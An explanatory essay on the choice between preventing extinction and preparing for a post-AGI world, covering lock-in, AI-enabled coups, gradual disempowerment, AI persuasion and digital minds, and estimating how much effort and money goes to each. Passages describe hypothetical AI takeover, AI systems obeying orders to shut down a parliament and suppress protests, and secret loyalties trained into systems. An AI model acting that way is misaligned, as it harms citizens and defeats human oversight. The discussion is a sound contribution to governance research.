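# Should altruists prepare for a world where AGI is common, or only try to prevent extinction?

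## What is the choice, and where did it come from?

Altruists who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over which future to prepare for. Most have tried to stop AI from killing humanity or taking permanent control of it. Others assume that people survive, and ask who will hold power, wealth and legal rights once very capable AI is an ordinary part of life. The disagreement developed mostly within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It affects where they donate and which jobs they take.

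Two people can agree that AI could go very badly but disagree about where one more person would do more good. One might join a team that tests AI systems for signs of resisting human control, in the hope of stopping an AI from killing everyone. The other might draft rules on who may command automated armies, who receives the income from AI labour, and whether an AI system can hold rights.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and it is common once many people and organisations use it routinely. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Software that took over most office work but could not do original science might be transformative without being AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person or group of people.

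Much of the claimed importance of the rule-drafting job comes from *lock-in*, a state in which values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists a permanent world government and an early division of the resources beyond Earth among the things that could lock in after AGI arrives. Voters may not be able to undo either one as they could repeal a bad tax law.

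### The next person, not the whole field

In March 2025 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a debate on a version of this choice. In *Announcing*, the organiser, Tremlett (2025), asked users how far they agreed that lowering the risk of "our extinction" is a better use of effort "on the margin" than improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett explained that "on the margin" meant the question was about the next talented person or funder with no prior leaning either way.

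*Marginal impact* is the difference that one more person or one more dollar makes, as distinct from what the whole field achieves. A problem can matter enormously in total and still be a poor place for a newcomer, because the people already there have taken the most useful jobs. Effective altruists usually estimate marginal impact from three quantities. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, *neglectedness* is how little money and labour the problem receives, and *tractability* is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. In a form that lets the units cancel:

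one more person's impact = (value of solving the whole problem) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage that one person adds to the resources)

Neglectedness enters through the last factor, since one person is a large addition to a small field. As an invented example, suppose solving problem A is worth 100 units, 1,000 people work on it, and 1% more people would solve 0.05% of it. A newcomer adds 0.1% to the workforce, solves 0.005% of the problem and does 0.005 units of good. Suppose solving problem B is worth 50 units, 50 people work on it, and 1% more people would solve 0.02% of it. A newcomer there adds 2%, solves 0.04% and does 0.02 units of good, four times as much, although B is smaller and harder to make progress on. But this result depends heavily on the tractability figure. If 1% more people solved only 0.005% of B, a newcomer would do equal good on either problem.

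The sum also shows why the choice looks different for a movement than for a person, who usually takes one job. A movement can split its people between the two options, and as more people join B, B's advantage shrinks until the next person would do as much good in either.

### Three meanings of "extinction"

People in this debate use "extinction" in at least three ways, and a person's answer can reverse depending on which one they mean. *Human extinction* means that no members of the human lineage remain, including descendant species and uploads (human minds copied onto computers). *Total extinction* means that no intelligent life that began on Earth remains, whether biological or artificial. Some people use the word loosely for *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes, whether or not anyone dies.

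| What happens | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Extinction in the loose sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and people live on | No | No | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and builds its own civilisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| A plague kills everyone; another species later evolves high intelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| A plague kills everyone and no intelligent life follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
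| A human dictator uses AI to rule for ever | No | No | No |

Suppose an engineer writes monitoring software that catches an AI system seizing control. Without her software, the system would have run the world and kept some humans alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the way people conserve giant pandas. In the loose sense, her work prevented extinction. Under either strict definition, humanity would not have gone extinct, so the same work counts as improving a future in which people survive, as do rules for automated armies.

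Tremlett gave "our" extinction in the debate statement the strictest meaning, the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, because he thought most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. He accepted the odd result that if conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, the debate would not count that as extinction. However, he noted that people often treat a future with only a small population, living on Earth for a relatively short time, as if it were extinction, because it holds so little value compared with a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy.

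This did not settle how people should vote. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Tremlett that a takeover would typically not kill nearly everyone, so his vote depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction. Tremlett said he was not sure, and later advised people to agree if they valued preventing takeover mainly because it avoids extinction, and to disagree if they valued it for another improvement, such as more democratic control of the future. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought that AI risk deserved the most attention, but that almost all of it concerned the value of futures where "we" survive, even if every human died. Someone with that view could prioritize AI safety and still vote against the extinction side.

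The same ambiguity came up a year later in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Hutchinson (2026) wrote there that many longtermists (people who give great weight to effects on the very distant future) see misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from people's, as by far the most likely cause of human extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill replied under her post that AI safety is about who guides the future, since an AI that disempowered humanity would still settle space. The disagreement is partly about what "extinction" means and partly about facts. MacAskill also expects the human species to outlive most AI takeovers, which another commenter doubted.

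So a person who has to choose may do better to consider four aims instead of two. She could try to ensure that intelligence from Earth has a future at all, to keep that future under human rather than AI control, to improve futures that humans control, or to improve futures that AI systems control, in case they come. Most AI safety research serves the second aim. *Extinction-prevention work* aims to lower the chance that humanity dies out. It may or may not include work on human control, so an estimate of what it achieves means little unless the author says whether that work is included. *Post-AGI work* aims to improve how societies turn out once AGI is common, given that people survive.

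### From Bostrom's rule to the 2025 debate

The case for putting survival first owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He described four kinds of disaster. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into anything more advanced. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything that people value. Only a bang requires extinction, so the concept covered more than extinction from the start.

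Even the bangs included an ambiguous case. Bostrom placed among them a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a maths problem. Humanity is gone in that scenario, but a very capable intelligence built on Earth is still running. Greenblatt and Tremlett got stuck 23 years later on whether such an intelligence counts as "Earth-originating intelligent life".

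Bostrom advised altruists to follow a rule of thumb he named *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He feared that they would otherwise put their effort into projects that feel good and achieve little. He also argued that existential risk was neglected. In a footnote, he wrote that a million dollars could vastly increase research on existential risks but would make almost no difference if spent on world peace. That research field has grown since, and advocates of post-AGI work now use the same reasoning to argue that their own work is more neglected.

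Maxipok treats all acceptable outcomes as equal, so an altruist who followed it strictly would do nothing to turn a barely acceptable future into a superb one. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, stated a broader aim, based on the view that the general trajectory along which humanity's descendants develop matters most in expectation. On this view, an existential catastrophe is one extreme change of trajectory among many, and smaller changes may also last. The men who wrote the United States Constitution, for example, could easily have written a different one, and later generations have found the one they wrote hard to change.

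*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes and disputes Bostrom's reply that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time. If futures are like this, an altruist who secures an acceptable outcome has secured nearly all the possible value. But if good futures vary widely in value and do not improve in this way, an altruist who follows maxipok overlooks most of the possible gains. Much of the later argument is about which of these views is correct.

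A reader whom Beckstead persuaded would still have needed a job to do. Finnveden (2024), in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, published in January of that year, listed projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came within about ten years, and that were not mainly about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or about controlling them. Most would be worth doing even if aligned AI were certain. They fell under five heads:

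- governance during explosive technological growth, for instance norms for how states and AI companies should behave when an intelligence explosion is possible
- helping people reach correct beliefs, for instance through laws against manipulative persuasion by AI
- the sentience and rights of digital minds
- backup plans for misaligned AI
- cooperation and bargaining between AI systems, and between the people who use them

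The backup plans aim to give AI systems somewhat better dispositions in case humans fail to align them and lose control. They do not fit the usual picture of post-AGI work because they concern futures controlled by AI.

The question reached a wider audience in March 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published on 11 March, argued that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, on matters from AI-enabled autocracy to the moral standing of digital beings. The EA Forum's debate week began six days later. Tremlett picked the topic partly because people were starting projects under names such as "post-AGI governance", and he wanted to know whether these were necessary or a tangent. He made the two sides mutually exclusive, so that someone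 who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would vote "agree" rather than choose a middle position. Dan Keys, a commenter, objected that the same work, such as preventing AI takeover, might be the best way both to prevent extinction and to improve the future, in which case voters would be comparing it with itself.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, August 2025), the first essay in a series, distinguishes Surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from Flourishing (improving the future that people get if they avoid those catastrophes). MacAskill thinks Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably less tractable, and he calls doubts about its tractability the strongest argument against his view.

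By May 2026 Hutchinson had the impression that longtermists had shifted a long way towards risks other than extinction, above all the concentration of extreme power in a few human hands. The people she asked attributed this to changes in the world. They said that alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, and that AI was advancing fast, but gradually enough for people to plan to seize control of it. They also said that the United States government seemed unusually hostile to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers. Hutchinson suspected social causes too, because a broad coalition can rally more easily against concentrated power than against extinction, which many people find implausible. Her evidence is conversations and her own sense of the community. Tobias Häberli, who commented on her post, remembered more talk of positive long-term visions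 a decade earlier, and thought that the focus on extinction had peaked only two or three years before she wrote.

Few of the people who favour the shift want to abandon extinction prevention. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority", and *Beyond Existential Risk*, which criticises maxipok, grants that reducing existential risk remains important. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes the transition to a post-AGI society as "a major focus (but far from the only focus)" for the movement. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, urges readers to work on averting terrible outcomes that leave humanity alive "and not only on preventing extinction". Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best". An altruist can therefore think that nearly every newcomer should work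 on survival and still see some value in the rule-drafting job. Most of the live disagreement is over what share of newcomers should work on survival.

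## What could go badly if AGI is common and people survive?

People could survive the arrival of AGI but lose their say over who governs them, or use AI to greatly harm other beings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists such developments alongside AI takeover and new weapons as *grand challenges*. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together.

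This is a low bar. A one-in-ten chance that a totalitarian regime would permanently seize 1% of all resources and waste them would roughly meet it. The problems on the list therefore put a lot of value at risk, but they are not necessarily as important as extinction.

### A small group uses AI to take control

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders, and a coalition of supporters who prefer him to his rivals. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check on his power once it does such jobs better than the best human experts.

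Suppose a government replaces most of its soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems because they are cheaper and more capable. The systems obey a chain of command headed by a few people. A president who has just lost an election orders them to close parliament. Human officers might have refused such an extraordinary order, but the AI systems were trained only to obey, so some carry it out while others break up the protests. The president can then make more copies of the most loyal system, so he need not fear that the next generation of officers will think differently.

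In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), the podcast host Rob Wiblin and Davidson discuss other routes to a coup. Plotters might subvert an existing military, or a private group might build its own AI-controlled force. A developer could also train a secret loyalty into a system, which would behave normally until its maker needed it. *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

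Political scientists have studied rulers' dependence on their supporters in detail, so that part of the argument is well supported. Nobody knows how an AI system would respond to an order to overthrow a government, though it might refuse. Finnveden notes in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that a system trained both to follow the law and to obey its superiors may behave unpredictably when the two conflict, because nothing in its training resembled the situation. He proposes that people list many cases in which the usual authorities disagree, decide in advance what the AI should do in each, and train it accordingly. Opposition parties and allied governments could have the right to inspect the systems. Davidson and colleagues also propose auditing systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

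In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a ruler with total power to be bad. The process of gaining such power has usually selected for bad people, as it did with Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and a ruler without equals stops hearing objections that might improve his values. But someone who took power through AI might need technical foresight more than cruelty, and there are no past cases to check. MacAskill also acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power, because a single strong actor might get the world through a period in which many others could destroy it.

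### A temporary lead becomes permanent

Power could also concentrate without a coup. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the one with a head start stays ahead by the same ratio. But if growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*², and the leader is one unit of time ahead on the same curve:

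leader's size ÷ follower's size = *e*^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t*+1)

The leader is about 20 times larger than the follower at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, even though both follow the same path. This toy formula assumes that the follower cannot catch up by copying the leader's inventions, although poorer countries have often done so.

A country or company that led in AGI could use its advantage to claim resources in space first, and so come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them any poorer. Earth intercepts only roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and many materials that are scarce here are abundant in asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land.

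The same could happen with other stars. About ten billion galaxies are within reach in principle. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe for each to 99% of the speed of light would take at least 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules in total, which the Sun gives off in about fifteen seconds. It is much less certain that a probe that small could start a civilisation, or that whoever settled a star system could hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think defenders would have the advantage, partly because a cloud of dust could destroy an attacker arriving at close to the speed of light, but they know of no standard treatment of the question.

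A lawyer could work on this now by drafting a treaty clause that takes effect only when it is needed. For example, it might require United Nations approval for any claim on resources beyond Earth once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. States would give up little by agreeing to it today, when nobody knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one is nearly sixty years old.

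### States and firms stop needing people

In both of these cases, somebody seeks power. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called *gradual disempowerment*, which can happen without anyone seeking power and without hostile AI. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because governments and markets cannot run without them. AI that replaces human labour and judgement could gradually weaken both kinds of influence in the economy, culture and the state.

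For example, a hypothetical country might tax wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, and never change either rate. As AI systems took over more of the work, output would grow, but most of the new income would go to the systems' owners.

| | Before AGI | Much work automated | Nearly all work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 2,700 | 9,800 |
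| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Tax from capital | 60 | 405 | 1,470 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 495 | 1,530 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% | 4% |

The government ends up with more than six times its original revenue, so it could treat its people very generously, but it has less reason to. At the start, a policy that raised wages by 1% brought in 1.8 units of tax, and one that raised capital income by 1% brought in 0.6. By the end, the same policies bring in 0.6 and 14.7. When a data centre and a housing estate compete for the same land and electricity, the finance ministry now has a strong reason to back the data centre. A general strike would once have cut off most of the government's income, but now it threatens 4% of it.

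People could lose their influence over government without anyone deciding that they should. A finance ministry might hand its audits to AI, then its budget forecasts, then the drafting of tax law, because AI does each job better. The police and the army might do the same. Citizens would still vote, but they would choose between programmes that AI systems wrote, after reading news that AI systems selected.

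The tax arithmetic is sound if wages shrink relative to capital income and the state can still tax capital. The shrinking of wages is a plausible forecast, since AGI can by definition do nearly all intellectual work, but people might keep paying for human nurses, musicians or priests, and manual jobs could take longer to automate. Owners might also move their AI systems abroad, which would leave the government with less money as well as less reason to spend it on citizens.

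There is some evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they do not need. Saudi Arabia lives largely on oil, levies no income tax on wages and holds no national elections. Norway also grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found any. Political scientists still dispute how much of the pattern oil explains. On the other hand, richer countries are more often democratic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count this among the reasons for hope. However, most of those countries grew rich by employing educated workers, so this link may not extend to wealth that AGI produces without them.

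The later links are conjecture. No state has run without human soldiers and officials, so there is no record of how such a state would treat its people. No one has measured whether losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another enough to become irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It is also unclear whether the result should count as AI takeover. AI systems would run most of what matters, but people would have handed over each function willingly, and a few owners might still be in charge.

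One concrete job is to measure how far disempowerment has gone, which Kulveit and colleagues call for. A national statistics office could begin with two yearly figures: the share of public revenue that comes from wages and the share of official decisions that no person reviews. If the first fell steadily and the second rose steadily, voters would have a warning while the government still depended on them.

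### Would elections, property and law hold?

Jedlička's main objection to gradual scenarios, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that their citizens are strangely passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, workers who expect to become unnecessary might force a change of policy years before they do.

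People who lose their jobs can still use elections to influence the government, since their votes keep the same legal weight. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians still court them. But pensioners have working children and live in states that need workers, so their political influence is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where almost nobody's work is needed.

Property might protect people better. If a public fund owned 5% of the capital in the last column of the table, it would receive 490 units a year, compared with the 600 that all workers together earned before AGI. A modest stake, acquired early, could therefore replace most wages. The fund would still need courts to uphold its claim and police to enforce the rulings against the owners of the other 95%. AI officials might apply the law more strictly than human officials do, if whoever trained them wanted that.

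Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. He thinks some of the most consequential disruptions may come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. But he does not show that the people who resist would win, and much of the successful resistance of the past, especially strikes, worked because somebody needed the people who took part. So elections, property and law seem most likely to hold if citizens use them to secure taxes, shares or rights while they are still needed.

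Researchers discussed many of these questions at a 2025 workshop on post-AGI outcomes, which produced no joint findings. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition has sometimes forced states to treat their own citizens badly. If that is right, the invented country might neglect its people because a rival that neglected its own would grow faster. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that when there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. Two real states might not reach that equilibrium, and the result does not cover a world with many competitors.

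The keynote speakers looked further ahead. Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", actors who want to turn all available resources into copies of themselves as fast as possible. A society that spent part of its wealth on art or on care for the weak would grow more slowly than the locusts. Richard Ngo assumed there would be great inequality of power and intelligence, and suggested aiming for healthy relations between unequals, like those between parent and child.

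One of the conference's organisers wrote afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a world that respects human interests after AGI. To the organiser, the best available plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. This is one person's judgement of a young field, and the organiser added that doom was not obvious either. The organiser also regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise predictions, and worried that a conference of experts would make outsiders think someone was already dealing with the problem.

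### AI persuasion damages public reasoning

To defend their position, voters must notice what is happening and agree on a response, and AI could make both harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that governments and others spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and advertisers spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where they can quickly measure what works. An AI system could write a different argument for each reader, track who changed their mind and adjust the next message. Anyone who could pay for it would have the equivalent of a large staff of skilled lawyers and lobbyists for any cause.

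AI could damage public debate even if it never changed anyone's mind, because people might refuse to be persuaded of anything. Someone who knows that a machine can make a convincing case for any claim has a reason to dismiss convincing cases, including true ones. She might even ignore a warning from her government, backed by good evidence, that she was losing her influence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. They point to an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work by the same researchers suggests that the model persuaded people mostly by citing facts. The experiment shows that AI can correct false beliefs when someone sets it up to do so, but not whether AI will correct more false beliefs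 than it spreads once political campaigns have the same tools.

The concrete project is to build AI fact-checkers that people on different sides would trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting from Community Notes on the social network X, which users write and rate to add context to viral claims. An AI version could respond faster, point out manipulative arguments as well as false statements, and build a public record of its accuracy. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) includes a more ambitious option, an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions.

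### People mistreat digital minds

If some *digital minds* (minds that run on computers) can suffer, a prosperous and democratic society could also mistreat them in enormous numbers. Scientists do not know what makes a being conscious, so companies may build billions of AI systems before anyone knows whether the systems feel anything.

Commercial pressure will make it harder to tell whether AI systems are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies will make systems that act as if they have feelings whether or not they do. Companies will also have reason to train systems to deny that they are conscious or to prefer servitude, since an AI with rights would be expensive to own. In either case, a system's claims about itself would be weak evidence. Owners would also select AI systems for productivity, as poultry farmers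 did with broiler chickens, which now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s and reach market weight in about seven weeks.

Giving AI systems too many rights could also go badly. If a country of ten million voters gave each AI system a vote, anyone with enough computers could run eleven million copies of one system and hold a permanent majority within a day. Rights to own property and make contracts would carry smaller risks, but they could speed up the gradual disempowerment of humans by giving AI systems more legitimate power.

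But some rights might make a takeover less likely. MacAskill told Wiblin that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose, and he would like AI systems to be in the same position. If an AI system had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, and valued money in proportion to the amount, people would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try. A system that disliked risk, as most people do, would settle for less. MacAskill therefore suggests that developers train AI systems to avoid risk and then pay them under contracts the systems have reason to trust.

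Altruists could draft minimum standards for any digital mind that might be sentient. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such a mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. They also point out that, unlike with a human, an owner could let a digital mind shut itself down and then reload an earlier copy. A right to leave would therefore mean little unless the law also stopped owners from reloading a mind that chose to shut down.

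### Does a record of past wrongs predict future ones?

A society can do something terrible without recognising it as wrong, and digital minds may be only one example of this problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in a July 2026 guest essay for 80,000 Hours that people should expect this by default. He quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name a society other than their own that did not practise oppressive discrimination, wage unnecessary wars or approve of torture. Most past societies did not see what was wrong with their own conduct. He adds that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago. A civilisation's errors will also do more damage if it can reshape galaxies.

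However, societies have corrected many of these wrongs. Most states once permitted slavery and judicial torture, and now forbid them. This record might seem to support optimism that people will eventually recognise their errors.

A simple model helps to see how much corrections prove. Suppose serious moral errors arise at a steady rate, and each lasts for a while before society corrects it. Then:

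average number of errors at any moment = errors that arise per century × centuries that each one lasts

If two errors arise per century and each lasts two centuries, a society has four at a time on average. If they also arise independently, the chance that it has none at a given time is *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%. If the society learns to correct errors within one century, the average falls to two and the chance of having none rises to about 14%. If correction takes only 25 years, the chance is about 61%. These figures are invented, but they show that a society could correct every error and still almost always be committing some. Past corrections support optimism only if societies now correct errors much faster or make fewer new ones.

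AGI could bring new kinds of minds, which would give people new ways to do wrong. Good advice from AI could help people notice these wrongs sooner, but if a society used AI to entrench its values, an error might last indefinitely.

Williams's challenge has two weaknesses. Societies copy their neighbours, so a thousand societies that kept slaves are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The historical record also shows that wrongs were present but not how much of a society's total value they destroyed, and a future with one serious injustice might still be far better than no future.

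Whether the victims can resist also matters. Enslaved people, women and colonised nations helped to win their own freedom by revolting, organising and withholding their work. Animals cannot do this, and farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. Humans have sometimes acted for victims who could not organise, such as by passing laws against animal cruelty, but with much less success. The essay's argument is therefore more convincing about digital minds, which their makers may design never to object, than about the treatment of humans.

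Bentham's Bulldog is less worried about farm animals than this history might suggest. He thinks most people would happily end factory farming if they could, so a cheap substitute for meat might be enough. He worries more about wild animals, since most people want to keep nature as it is and don't see its suffering as a problem to solve. Digital minds are a hard case because treating them better could be very expensive if they did most of the economy's work.

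The essay's author doubts that people would listen if a wiser AI told them what is right. Many people who become convinced that they should stop eating meat or give more to charity carry on as before, and world leaders would probably ignore advice to fill the universe with happy digital minds. Companies might also train AI systems to repeat their customers' moral opinions. He proposes, among other things, work on AI systems that reflect on moral questions at length and are motivated to act on the answers. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* describes a more modest version, in which developers train a system to recognise questions where it has little data and must rely on intuition, and to defer to people on those.

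### Projects that address several of these problems

Proposals like these concern *AI character*, which is how a system tends to behave when its instructions are unclear, incomplete or harmful. Character could matter to every problem described so far, because copies of the same model may be talking to a president who orders an illegal attack, a company that wants customers to believe a falsehood and a minister who asks which beings deserve legal protection. MacAskill described the subject to Wiblin as choosing the personality of the entire world's workforce.

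He would like AI to have some concern for society in general and to help users reflect, without promoting any particular moral doctrine. He does not want it to follow harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones, or to pursue goals entirely its own. Wiblin pointed out that many people would find such an AI creepy, especially if the company that trained it did not share their values. The approach is also in tension with the aim of spreading power widely, because a handful of employees would have a great deal of power if they decided how most of the world's AI systems respond in a constitutional crisis.

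The practical task is to write down what an AI system should do in rare but important situations. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for example, how confident a system must be that a presidential order violates the constitution before it refuses to carry it out. If it refuses too readily, unelected engineers have in effect vetoed an elected government, and if it hardly ever refuses, it won't hinder a coup.

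Someone with no interest in AI character could choose from several other projects that bear on more than one of these harms:

- train civil servants to use advanced AI, and change the procurement rules that keep them from the best systems
- agree on a public signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers
- persuade rival states to promise each other a share of the benefits before anyone knows who will win, since most would prefer a certain 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them
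- organise AI researchers to refuse work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines, while those employers still need them

Sceptics can object that work on AI character will change little, because customers, competitors and governments will decide how AI systems behave. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) reply that these constraints may be loose, and that some changes would do a lot of good with little downside for the developer. This is more persuasive for rare emergencies than for everyday use. A company loses few customers if its AI refuses to help with a coup, but it may lose many if the AI keeps asking them to consider other people's interests.

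## How much more effort goes to preventing extinction?

Few people seem to work on most of the projects described so far. If so, one more person would be a large addition, which is one of the main reasons to choose post-AGI work. William MacAskill has twice estimated how much more effort goes to preventing extinction, but his estimates compare different things.

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, estimates that Flourishing is roughly 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. The estimate, which he calls a rough guess, compares all the money and labour that go to each, adjusted for quality. In May 2026, in a comment under Hutchinson's post on longtermists and extinction, he guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times more resources than work to stop a few people from using AI to gain extreme power. This second guess covers only those two problems, and only resources from effective altruists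 and the AI safety community.

The first estimate also depends on where MacAskill draws the line between Surviving and Flourishing. He counts a future as a failure to survive if something by 2100 has made it almost certain to have less than about 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. Preventing an AI takeover that would leave a future worth 1% of the best one therefore counts as Flourishing work. Someone who expects most takeovers to turn out like that should count many alignment researchers under Flourishing, which would shrink or reverse the gap. MacAskill counts most of them under Surviving because he has in mind the classic takeover, which destroys nearly everything of value.

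### How many people work on each?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The author guessed the size of each organisation from its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years had risen since the previous edition, and inferred that the new total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

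80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" are working to prevent extreme power concentration through AI, and that fewer do so full time. If a few dozen means 36, AI safety has about 30 times as many people, or about 60 times as many if the safety field is twice as large as counted. Both ratios fall within MacAskill's range.

Some of the 1,100 people don't belong on the extinction side. They include 50 at the European AI Office and 30 at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, who deal largely with ordinary regulation and present-day harms. Another eight work at Forethought and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. Removing all 90 lowers the ratio only from about 31 to about 28.

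People who do both kinds of work affect the ratio more. Liam Patell, for example, spoke at the 2025 workshop on post-AGI outcomes and works at GovAI, which has 40 staff in the count. If the 500 policy and advocacy staff spent a tenth of their time on post-AGI questions, they would add the equivalent of 50 people to the 36, and the ratio would fall to about 12. Nobody has surveyed the staff in any of these counts about how they divide their time, so 12 is as defensible as 30.

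Figures for other post-AGI problems are vaguer. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and on many other risks "in the tens". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no category for digital minds or space governance, so its total is little help in estimating the effort on either.

### How much money goes to each?

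Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, keeps a list of the main AI safety funders. The figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

More than half of the 2026 total is a planned $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field. That money is for catastrophic risks in general, while the 2025 figure for Coefficient covers published grants from two of its funds, so the two years are not quite comparable. Without Coefficient, the total still rises from about $160 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026.

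Manifund does not separate extinction prevention from post-AGI work. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, and some private funding. The 2025 total is about 140 times that $4 million. But the foundation Macroscopic gave about $30 million that year, and its interests include AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Counting all $30 million as post-AGI work would overstate spending on it, but would reduce the ratio to about 16.

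Funders' labels do not show how much money goes to preventing extinction and how much to preparing for a world where AGI is common. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, including $31 million through its Freedom Track, $8 million through its Fairness Track and $13 million through its Main Track. The Freedom and Fairness money did not necessarily go to liberty and equality after AGI. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) explains that evaluators in every track can consider any eligible application, so a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities could receive money through the Freedom Track. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the previous year's grants by recipient and puts about $29 million of $34 million under AI, a category too broad to separate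 the two aims.

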